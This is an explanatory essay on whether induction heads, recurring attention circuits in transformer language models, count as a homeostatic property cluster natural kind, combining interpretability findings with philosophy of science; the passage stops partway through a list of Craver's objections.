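# What keeps learned circuits recurring across training runs, and whether it can ground a natural kind

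## What is an induction head, and why might it be a natural kind?

An induction head is a component that forms inside neural networks trained on text. If "A B" has appeared in a text and A appears again, the induction head retrieves the B that followed the earlier A and makes the network more likely to predict B. Nobody programs this component into the network. It forms again in networks trained from different random starting points and in models of very different sizes.

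Philosophers distinguish natural kinds, such as zinc, from groupings that are only convenient labels. On an influential account from the philosopher Richard Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some causal process keeps together. Anyone who calls induction heads a natural kind in this sense therefore has to identify the process that keeps their properties together.

### How a network learns to predict text

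These networks are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values.

Training changes the network's weights. A program feeds the network a passage and checks, at each position, how much probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.61. The training objective, also called the loss, is the average penalty over the training text. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss locally,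 and the cycle repeats on more text. A training run is one complete fitting of a network's weights to a given dataset from a random starting point. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data.

Nothing in this procedure refers to copying or repeated phrases. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability take it apart and look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

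### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. At the start, the vector encodes the token at that position and little else. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. At the end, the network converts each vector into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens, and converts the logits into probabilities.

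A network with no layers between input and output can use only the current token to predict the next one. At best, it can reflect which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". To use earlier text, a network has to move information from one position to another, and attention heads do this. Much of the standard description of how they work comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The study analyzed transformers with at most two layers, each containing only attention heads, and showed that a head's work divides into two parts with separate weights.

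The query-key part chooses where to read. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. For the current position i and each position j up to and including it, the head computes

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

where M is a matrix that combines the head's query weights and key weights. The query comes from the current position and the key from the position that the head might read. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and these shares are the head's attention.

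The output-value part chooses what to write:

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ N xⱼ

Here N combines the value and output weights. The head transforms the vector at each position it attends to with N, weights the result by that position's share of the attention, and adds the weighted results to the vector at position i.

A single layer of such heads can already copy in a limited way. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models did a significant amount of copying. But these heads copied an earlier token only to places where the statistics of the training text made it plausible. They were also rather crude, because a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay". Its query-key part relates "keep" to the current word and its output-value part relates "keep" to the next word, but no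 part depends on all three words together.

### The induction circuit, step by step

In a two-layer network, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that in their small two-layer models, heads combined in this way mainly to form induction heads.

The circuit uses two heads to predict the next token in a sequence such as "A B C A", where the letters stand for any tokens. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and records that earlier token at the current position. The second, the induction head, is in a later layer. At position 4, its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys come from the previous-token head's records, so the score is high wherever the recorded token is A.

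| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head | Does it match the query A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none, since nothing comes before | no |
| 2 | B | A came just before | yes |
| 3 | C | B came just before | no |
| 4 | A | C came just before | no |

For example, suppose position 2 scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. Softmax then gives position 2 e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 98%, of the head's attention. The output-value part reads the token there, B, and adds a vector to position 4 that raises the logit of B. If it raises that logit by 3, the odds on B go up by a factor of e³, or about 20. A probability of 1% becomes about 17%, and if B does come next, the loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 1.78.

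The second head depends on the previous-token head. Without it, the keys encode only the tokens themselves, so the query A matches position 1, where the earlier A stands, and the second head copies A when it should copy B. To match position 2 instead, the second head needs the information that A came before, which is absent from position 2 until an earlier head moves it there. Two heads in the same layer can't do this together, because they work in parallel on the same input and neither receives the other's output. The previous-token head therefore has to be in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the induction heads they found as "totally reliant" on the previous-token head, and they found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

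If the earlier text contains no match, the head attends to the first token of the sequence, a special marker, and contributes almost nothing. If there is a match, the head can continue token by token and reproduce a whole passage. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where induction heads favour the continuation "sat on the mat".

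Two tests support the claim that the heads compute this. The first used a string of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Statistics about English could not help with such a string, yet the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The second test examined the weights directly. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves, or copies them, should have mostly positive eigenvalues (roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that the output reinforces the input along some direction), whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, both the matching step and the copying step were strongly positive on this measure. Elhage and colleagues admit that the measure is an imperfect sign of copying, but it agrees with the behaviour and is a different kind of evidence.

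### What would make it a kind

A natural kind is a grouping that supports inference from some members to others because of how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts the instances of zinc with a group consisting of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of zinc can expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature, but measurements of the column don't support inferences about Caesar.

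More plausible categories can also fail to be natural kinds. White things have something in common, but, as John Stuart Mill remarked in the nineteenth century, they do not form a kind, because very little else follows from being white. Jade fails because it looks like one mineral but is actually two, so a finding about one piece may not hold for the next.

Induction heads look more promising as a natural kind than white things do. Suppose a researcher gives an unfamiliar transformer a random sequence repeated once and finds a head that attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. If induction heads are a kind, she can also expect the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, and an earlier layer to contain a previous-token head that supplies the keys. Disabling the head should make the network worse at in-context learning, which means improving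 at a task from material in the input without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues report this last effect in small models.

None of these expectations follows from logic alone. A head's query-key and output-value parts have separate weights, so the head could attend to the right token and then write something useless. In trained networks, attending to the right token and copying it occur together, and this needs an explanation.

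The history of the name fits this picture fairly well. Olsson and colleagues say that in their earlier work they found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and called the heads in that cluster induction heads. They then adopted a stricter definition. A head counts if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the attended token (copying). The definition covers only behaviour, because working out the mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models.

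Two heads could pass the behavioural test for an induction head but have different circuits behind them, just as jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that are both called jade. Elhage and colleagues point out that transformers whose vectors carry information about position can produce the same behaviour with a second algorithm.

Being manufactured does not by itself stop something from belonging to a natural kind. Synthetic vitamin C, for example, is the same compound as the vitamin C in an orange. It is less clear whether a kind can be natural if all its members are artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions bismuth germanate, a wholly synthetic crystal used in particle detectors, and treats its status as open to debate. The same question applies to induction heads, since every known example is artificial.

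### Boyd's account and the four candidates

On a traditional view, each kind has an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else has, as every atom of gold has 79 protons. Biological species fit this view badly because their members vary, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) is a standard source for an alternative modeled on species, the homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kind. An HPC kind is a family of properties that tend to occur together because a causal process, which Boyd calls a homeostatic mechanism, keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member, and the kind's borders may be vague.

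Human height shows how the account is meant to work. Very few people grow taller than 2.5 metres, and several processes keep it that way. Interbreeding mixes genes across the population, so each generation broadly resembles the last. Shared development sets outer limits, since a human body on course to reach 4 metres would fail early in life. Selection also keeps extreme height rare, because the disorders that cause it tend to shorten life and reduce the number of descendants. Unusual individuals still appear occasionally, but their departures from the norm are unlikely to persist.

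These processes entitle a biologist to generalise. After examining some members of a species, she can expect the next one to be similar, because the causes that shaped the first ones are still at work on the others. Without such causes, the resemblance might be a coincidence, and she would have no reason to expect it to continue. Some dispute that a kind needs a mechanism, or that there is a clear fact about where one mechanism ends and another begins. The philosopher Matthew Slater, for example, holds that the stability of the cluster is what matters, whatever produces it.

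For induction heads, there are four obvious places to look for a process of this sort.

- The statistics of the training data could produce recurrence because text is full of repeated names and phrases, so that networks trained on different texts still meet the same regularity.
- The training objective could produce it because copying from earlier in the text improves next-token prediction, and every run therefore favours weights that copy.
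- The architecture could produce it because attention heads stacked in layers make this two-step computation easy to build and leave few other ways of getting the same result.
- The dynamics of gradient descent could produce it because a long series of small local changes may lead from many different starting weights to the same circuit.

Every ordinary training run involves all four, so induction heads could keep appearing because of any one of them or several acting together. Only experiments that change one while holding the others fixed can separate their effects. The question is which of the four, if any, does for induction heads what interbreeding, shared development and selection do for a species.

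## Which properties of induction heads recur, and how reliably?

Any explanation of why induction heads recur has to start with what it is that recurs. Researchers associate five properties with these heads:

- The head matches prefixes, which means that it attends to whatever followed the current token's earlier occurrence.
- The head copies the token it attends to.
- The head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.
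- The head forms early in training, and abruptly.
- The network gets worse at copying from earlier text when a researcher removes the head.

Every induction head has the first two properties by the definition that Olsson and colleagues adopted. But heads with the matching pattern also tend to have the other four, and that tendency needs a causal explanation.

### How to score a head

The standard test for prefix matching uses a sequence of n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again. The token at position n + i is then the same as the token at position i, and an induction head at position n + i should attend to position i + 1. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that the head gives to the correct position:

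S = (1/n) Σᵢ a(n + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to n

Here a(j, k) is the share of the head's attention that goes from position j to position k. In the sequence "7 2 9 7 2 9", positions 4, 5 and 6 should attend to positions 2, 3 and 4 respectively. A head that gives those positions 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention scores 0.8, and a perfect head scores 1. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeat 50 random tokens once and average the score over 1,000 such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly over every available position would score about 0.014 on these sequences.

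The prefix-matching score doesn't measure what the head writes, so copying needs a separate test. Both properties come in degrees. In a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), Olsson and colleagues found one head that repeats text literally and scores 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which helps the model translate between English, French and German, scores 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying. They count both as induction heads.

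### The survey of 2022

The first broad evidence of recurrence came from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. The models ranged from one layer to 40. Some contained only attention heads, while others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately.

Induction heads formed in every standard model with at least two layers and in none with a single layer. They formed suddenly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the difference in loss between the 50th token of a passage and the 500th, where the model has more text to draw on. That difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, in small and large models alike.

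This is good evidence that induction heads recur across model sizes, but weaker evidence that they recur across repeated runs. Each model was trained only once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so the survey can't show how much two runs of the same model would differ. The large models had only about 15 saved snapshots each, which makes it less certain that their induction heads formed abruptly. The experiments that removed heads covered only the small models.

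The paper includes two replications by outside researchers. In one, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found induction heads reliably in two-layer models that contain only attention heads. He then replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. When the previous-token head attended only to the previous token, 99% of its contribution survived. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches preserved about 65%, and a rule that also matched the last two tokens preserved another 10%. The usual description of the previous-token head is therefore almost complete, but the description of the induction head omits the attention responsible for about a quarter of its contribution.

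### Newer checks on models, sizes and seeds

More recently, Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, scored the heads in eight small open models from three families built by different organizations (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia). The top scores ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large, even though the best head in any model will beat the average one.

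Removing the heads gave a less uniform result. Saldaña Ulloa disabled the top-scoring head in each model, measured how much worse the model became at completing copied sequences, and compared this with the effect of disabling each of 24 random heads. In one OPT model and two Pythia models, disabling the top head did more damage than disabling random heads, by 2 to 10 standard deviations. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance. Disabling the MLP layer at the same depth often did at least as much damage as disabling the head. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

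GPT-2's induction heads may still contribute to copying despite these results, because a model with several of them may keep copying when one is removed. Olsson and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own removal experiments, since two heads that do the same job can hide each other's importance. Removing all the high-scoring heads together would be a better test. So far, the attention pattern has recurred much more reliably than the damage from removing a single head.

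The Pythia models are especially useful for studying recurrence because EleutherAI, the research group that trained them, published snapshots from throughout their training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used these snapshots to follow circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, close to the earlier finding. Although the models vary widely in size, they all belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so their agreement is limited evidence that the timing would recur in other models.

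Repeated runs of the same model are rarer. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) helps fill this gap with 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed both the starting weights and how the training text was split into batches. Training followed a similar course in almost every run, and the only two clear outliers were 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked. Accuracy began to improve at about the point when induction heads form in other studies, but van der Wal and colleagues inferred this connection from the timing and did not measure the heads.

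Models with similar training histories still gave different answers to some test questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when two models always agree. Models of the same size with different seeds reached only about 0.5.

The evidence for the previous-token head is more direct. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looks for previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. They formed at nearly the same time across seeds, but not in the same place. In the smallest, 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The study measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't establish that each supplies information to an induction head.

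### What changes from network to network

The exact location of an induction head does not recur. Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models and found most induction heads in the early-middle layers. Tom Lieberum, who contributed the other replication to the 2022 paper, found them mostly from the middle layers onward in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. A researcher can therefore guess roughly where to look, but can't predict the exact layer. The head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

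In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues measured how closely attention heads in one training run resemble those in another. They trained 26 variants of a GPT-like design, with 50 runs for each of the smaller variants and 5 for the largest. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, scoring similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). In a typical eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly.

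Individual heads vary most between runs in the middle layers, where induction heads are common. Induction heads may still recur there, because the measure compares a head's whole attention pattern. Two heads could both score 0.9 on repeated random tokens and still attend to different things in other text.

The number of induction heads also varies, and it depends on the cutoff a researcher chooses. In his two-layer models, Scherlis often found just one induction head and one previous-token head. For larger models, Yin and Steinhardt count the top-scoring 2% of heads as induction heads. This gives one in the smallest Pythia model they studied, which has 48 heads, and 24 in the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1,200. The convention is convenient for comparing models, but the resulting count mostly reflects how many heads a model has.

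A head may also change its role during training. Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" through training. Induction heads supply information to this circuit, and other heads, called name movers, copy the right name at the end. In one model, a head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads made up for such losses, and the circuit kept working in much the same way.

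Biderman and colleagues point out that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the details specific to each seed as noise. This seems reasonable for the location and number of induction heads, because neither affects what a researcher can infer about a head's other properties from its matching pattern.

### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads?

Researchers care about induction heads mainly because of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, although they described their evidence as correlational. Yin and Steinhardt dispute the idea, at least for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. They credit few-shot learning mainly to a different type of head, the function-vector head, whose output encodes the task the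 examples demonstrate.

The method for finding these heads comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Suppose the task is to name a country's capital.

1. The researchers give the model prompts with ten correct country–capital pairs and record each head's average output.
2. They shuffle the capitals in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. They replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much this raises the model's score for the correct capital.

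A head that raises the score a lot must carry information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt repeated this test over 37 tasks in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads.

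Because of this correlation, removing induction heads to see what they do can be misleading, since some of those heads may also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

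The result changed when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads then had the larger effect, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute is therefore about two abilities that share a name. A model can use earlier text to predict a repeated surname but be unable to infer a task from ten examples.

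Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning as precursors to function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They conjecture that induction is an early stage in forming the more complex mechanism. They also consider another explanation, that these heads still do induction alongside other work, which lowers their measured induction scores. But removing function-vector heads that show little sign of induction still does substantial damage, which counts against the second explanation. Removing heads from a finished model can't show whether induction was a necessary stage. To test that, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during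 training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

The share of in-context learning due to induction heads varies across models. In the smallest model, the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but in the large models their effects differed. Someone who finds an induction head in a new model can expect it to help with repeated text, but can't assume that few-shot learning depends on it.

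### Counting by behaviour or by mechanism

Researchers also disagree, often without saying so, about what makes a head an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt rely on the attention score alone, as does Saldaña Ulloa. Olsson and colleagues require copying as well. A stricter criterion would require the circuit itself, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys.

Every induction head that Olsson and colleagues found in the small attention-only models they analysed had the standard circuit, so the choice made no difference there. But in GPT-2 they report evidence of an alternative that relies on information about position. In the sequence "A B C A", an earlier head at position 4 finds the previous A at position 1 and records that position. The induction head shifts the recorded position forward by one, attends to position 2 and copies B. The behaviour is the same as in the standard circuit,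 but the earlier head finds a matching token instead of recording the token immediately before it.

The models in the 2022 survey could not develop this second circuit because their design does not add such information to the vectors. Their agreement on the standard circuit is therefore weaker evidence about transformers in general than it first appears. The high attention scores in GPT-2 models also don't establish which of the two circuits produces them.

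The behavioural test can also miss related heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes heads in another model, GPT-J, that attend to the answers in a prompt's worked examples, much as induction heads would, but don't show this kind of attention on repeated random tokens. The table shows how the criteria classify each type of head.

| What the head does | Attention score alone | Attention and copying | Standard circuit |
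|---|---|---|---|
| Matches and copies, using a previous-token head | counts | counts | counts |
| Matches and copies, using recorded positions | counts | counts | does not count |
| Matches, but lowers the logit of the attended token | counts | does not count | does not count |
| Attends to answers in worked examples, but fails on random tokens | does not count | does not count | unknown |

How well the evidence supports the claim that induction heads are universal therefore depends on the criterion used to identify them. The claim is well supported if the criterion is a high attention score, since researchers have found high-scoring heads in several model families and many sizes of model. Evidence for the standard circuit comes mainly from small models, and GPT-2 looks like an exception.

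### Weak and strong universality

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar circuits. In the strong version, they all develop the same circuit for a given task. In the weak version, their circuits come from a limited family, and which of these a network develops may depend on its design or on chance.

Bali and colleagues regard the choice between strong and weak universality as unresolved. Yin and Steinhardt think their results count against strong universality, because the importance of induction heads changes so much with scale. The second circuit in GPT-2 is arguably a more direct problem for strong universality, because the networks seem to solve the same narrow task in different ways. Both findings are compatible with weak universality.

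An HPC kind allows its members to vary, so it doesn't need strong universality. But each of the four candidates has to explain why transformers with at least two layers reliably develop, early in training, heads that match and copy using the output of a head in an earlier layer. If the two circuits recur for unrelated reasons, "induction head" may name two different kinds, as "jade" names both jadeite and nephrite.

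## What would count as a homeostatic mechanism for a learned circuit?

Researchers wrote the definition of an induction head, so a sceptic could say that the definition is all the heads have in common. Boyd's account answers a similar charge. According to Boyd, the philosopher Ian Hacking held that when the members of a group share only a family resemblance, what groups them is "not nature but people in concert". Boyd replied that people can't choose such a grouping freely if they want to use it for induction and explanation, because the causal structure of the world then determines which properties belong in the cluster.

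Boyd supports this with a problem he finds in John Locke. If a substance's powers depend on its microscopic structure, but people drew the substance's boundaries arbitrarily, a chemist has no reason to think that the next sample shares that structure, and so no basis for even guessing its powers.

A homeostatic mechanism is meant to supply that reason. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2014) quotes the list of mechanisms that Boyd gave for species in 1999. The list includes gene exchange, shared selection pressures, constraints on development, reproductive isolation between populations, groups of genes that have adapted to one another, and the effects that organisms have on their own niches. Boyd treats all of these as contributing to the stability of a species, so the mechanism need not be a single cause.

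### Holding one instance together and making the cluster recur

A process can keep a cluster of properties together within one individual, or it can make the same cluster appear in many individuals. The chemistry that keeps a liver cell working holds that cell's properties together, but it doesn't explain why another person's liver cells have the same properties, since each cell has its own chemistry.

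Slater calls a cluster of properties instance-stable if a thing that has them doesn't easily lose them. He calls it cliquishly stable if finding some of the properties in a thing reliably indicates that the rest are there too. His example of cliquish stability is five friends who go everywhere together. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can expect Sarah and Tim to be there, even if none of them stays long.

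Slater argues that instance stability is the wrong requirement for a natural kind. Some things change kind easily, and knowing that one thing keeps its properties doesn't help anyone predict the properties of another. A researcher who finds a head with the matching pattern in an unfamiliar network and infers that it also copies is relying on cliquish stability.

### What happens when the weights stop changing

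After a cold swim, shivering and other responses bring a person's temperature back to about 37°C. A trained network has no comparable mechanism, because ordinary use doesn't change its weights. If someone overwrites a previous-token head with random numbers, the induction heads that relied on it permanently lose their matching pattern. Other heads already in the network may compensate for the loss, but nothing rebuilds the damaged head.

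Part of the cluster depends on what happens while the network runs, since the induction head needs the previous-token head's output for every text. Matching and copying are not connected in this way. Setting a head's output-value weights to zero would stop the copying but leave its attention pattern on a given text unchanged. Nothing in the finished network makes these two properties occur together, yet they do in one network after another, so the explanation has to lie in training.

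While training continues, something closer to homeostasis may occur. Damage to a useful circuit raises the loss, and gradient descent then favours changes that bring it back down. These changes could restore the original circuit or build a substitute elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues saw heads drop out of a circuit during training while others made up for them, which suggests that training preserves a function more reliably than it preserves the particular heads that perform it. But those heads dropped out without being deliberately damaged, so a direct test would damage an induction head halfway through training and check whether its properties return together.

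### Is producing the cluster enough?

One reply to the difficulty is that Boyd never required a mechanism to keep properties together after first bringing them together. His 1991 definition, which Slater quotes, refers to "mechanisms that bring about their co-occurrence", and a process can do that and then stop. A mould explains why the thousand bricks it shaped are alike, even though it does nothing to a brick after the brick leaves it.

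Slater considers a similar reply for species, that reproduction and development are the stabilising mechanism because they copy traits from one generation to the next. He finds it ad hoc. Copying is imperfect enough to permit evolution, and the claim becomes trivial if copying counts as the mechanism only when traits happen to stay the same. He raises a related worry about enantiomers, which are molecules that mirror each other's shape. The structure of such a molecule explains why it keeps its properties, but the same explanation would apply to whatever properties it had.

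The same objection applies to training. Training produces everything in a network, including details that differ from seed to seed, such as which layer a head ends up in. Because citing training explains every outcome equally well, it doesn't explain why matching and copying appear together. The reply works only if it is narrowed to the claim that some identifiable feature of training makes these properties appear together in run after run.

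It also matters that training runs do not descend from one another. *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014) classes kinds that result from genetic reproduction and homeostasis as historical. Their homeostasis comes from the gene pool, where a gene can persist only if it is compatible with many different combinations of the genes already there. The reply accepts Boyd's point that other HPC kinds may have no such historical basis. Two networks trained from different random seeds inherit no weights from each other, so any resemblance between their circuits has to come from similar causes acting separately in each run. But if a company fine-tunes a downloaded model, the new model gets its induction heads by copying, and counting the two models as independent instances would overstate how often the heads recur.

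Biology offers a precedent for classifying things by how they developed. Nathan and Borghini's *Development and natural kinds* distinguishes a trait's evolutionary history from its developmental history, and argues that form, function and evolutionary history together are sometimes not enough to tell one trait from another. A training run resembles a developmental history because it is the process by which an individual network acquires its parts.

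### Stable paths

Another reply is that philosophers have misidentified what is stable about some kinds. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, propose that some kinds are stable paths of development. Homeorhesis means "similar flow". After a disturbance, a homeostatic system returns to a fixed state, whereas a homeorhetic system returns to a path, along which its properties may change a great deal.

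Their picture comes from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who compared a developing cell to a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys.

1. At a fork, called a bifurcation, a small difference can send the ball into one valley or another.
2. The walls of the valley then keep it on course despite minor disturbances, an effect called canalisation.
3. The ball tends towards a resting place, called an attractor, and it becomes difficult or impossible to reach the other valleys.

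On this account, a new kind begins at a fork, and things belong to the same kind if they follow the same path. Serpico and Guala apply this to agrarian states. As a population approaches the limit of what its land can support, the surplus shrinks, and the state may collapse, go through a long period of internal strife, or expand its territory. Two states of the same size and wealth may already be on different paths. Comparing them at a single date would miss the difference, which Serpico and Guala call a synchronic artefact.

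Serpico and Guala's picture suits training better than it suits most of their own examples. Gradient descent really does move downhill on a surface, the loss as a function of the weights, though this surface has millions or billions of dimensions. They admit that in many fields it is practically impossible to tell exactly when a fork occurred. But with networks, a researcher can restart a run from different saved snapshots, change the order of the remaining data, and see how early she has to intervene to get a different result.

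The account also allows for heads that change their role. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that some heads start by doing induction and later carry function vectors. Such a head would lose the cluster of induction properties, but it might stay on one developmental path throughout.

The account works less well for inferences about finished networks. Serpico and Guala describe a system that leaves its path at one fork and, after a later fork, reaches the same attractor by a new route. They count the new route as a different kind, just as a patient who has recovered may differ from someone who was never ill. Two heads with the same circuit could then belong to different kinds because one network took a detour. This seems wrong if we can infer copying from matching equally well in both heads. Serpico and Guala could answer that the detour might affect how each head changes under further training,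 but that matters little for a network whose weights no longer change.

A more general limitation concerns causes. If many training runs follow the same valley, the data, objective, architecture and update rule all contribute to its shape. The homeorhetic account redescribes what is stable without identifying which of these causes explains the stability.

Their discussion of cancer contains a useful warning for experiments. The disturbance that first started cells toward forming a tumour may no longer be what keeps them on that path, because later changes in the cells can keep them there instead. Similarly, a feature of the training text might cause a circuit to form that then persists without it.

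### Does a kind need a mechanism at all?

Slater would drop the requirement. He argues that homeostatic mechanisms are not sufficient for a natural kind, using the example of the thermostat in his guest room. It keeps the temperature steady only while it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, the thermostat's existence doesn't explain why the room stayed warm all week. He could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but the robot would need to be reliable too, and so on. Guests care about whether the temperature stays steady.

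A defender of Boyd can answer that a mechanism counts only if it is reliable enough under the conditions that matter for the science in question. Slater anticipates this reply and thinks it concedes most of his point, because the stability of the result then determines which mechanisms count.

Slater also argues that mechanisms are not necessary. An up quark has a fixed spin, charge and mass, and perhaps these properties occur together because of the laws of physics, with no process holding them together. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but do not interbreed, so gene exchange can't be what keeps them alike. Slater thinks much of their similarity persists because nothing has disturbed what they inherited from a common ancestor. He adds that a species may support good inferences in medicine or conservation even while natural selection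 is slowly breaking it up.

His alternative, the stable property cluster kind, needs only cliquish stability. Write [φ] for the whole cluster, [φₖ] for some part of it, and x for any individual. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many such parts and for every relevant supposition p,

p □→ ([φₖ]x ⇒ [φ]x)

The double arrow means that having the part makes x likely to have the whole cluster. The boxed arrow means that this connection would still hold if p were true. The definition also covers nested suppositions. Each p has to be compatible with the laws of nature and with the connection itself, and relevant to the field. For example, doctors care whether a heart attack would have been milder if the patient had received epinephrine sooner, but not whether it would have been milder if humans had evolved differently.

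Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, object that stability alone can't support some of the inferences scientists make. Biologists discovered tiny gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper, which synchronise its legs when it jumps. It was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, because such a complex feature is unlikely to be an accident. This expectation rested on the idea that whatever genetic, selective or developmental cause had produced the gears was at work in the other insects too. It didn't rest on known stability, because the gears weren't part of any cluster that biologists already knew to be stable.

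Their second objection is that a list of stable clusters doesn't show how one set of properties leads to another. The properties of gold change with temperature, and an organism's properties change as it grows. A scientist needs to know how such changes happen to treat the different states of gold, or of an organism, as states of one kind.

The objection about unknown properties seems right for learned circuits. Suppose a researcher discovers something new about the induction heads in one model and wants to know whether to expect it in a model with a different design. A record of stability across earlier models gives her some guidance, but she needs to know what caused that stability to tell whether the new design removes the cause.

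The disagreement affects the definition of a kind more than it affects the experiments. Slater accepts that finding a mechanism can help establish that a cluster is stable. According to Onishi and Serpico, Boyd conceded in 1999 that the properties of some HPC kinds may stick together without any homeostatic mechanism. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, concludes that some natural kinds consist of homeostatic clusters, but that being such a cluster isn't what defines a natural kind. Failing to find a mechanism would therefore count against calling induction heads an HPC kind, but they could still be another sort of natural kind.

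### Where does the mechanism end?

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, raised a different problem in 2009. Philosophers often define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities that together do something the parts could not do alone. Craver argued that on this definition, human purposes help to determine what the mechanism is. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems:

- The boundary problem is that many factors influence a mechanism's behaviour, and nature doesn't mark which of them are its parts.
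- The abstraction problem is that two mechanisms may be the same in outline and different in detail, so the number of kinds depends on the level of description.
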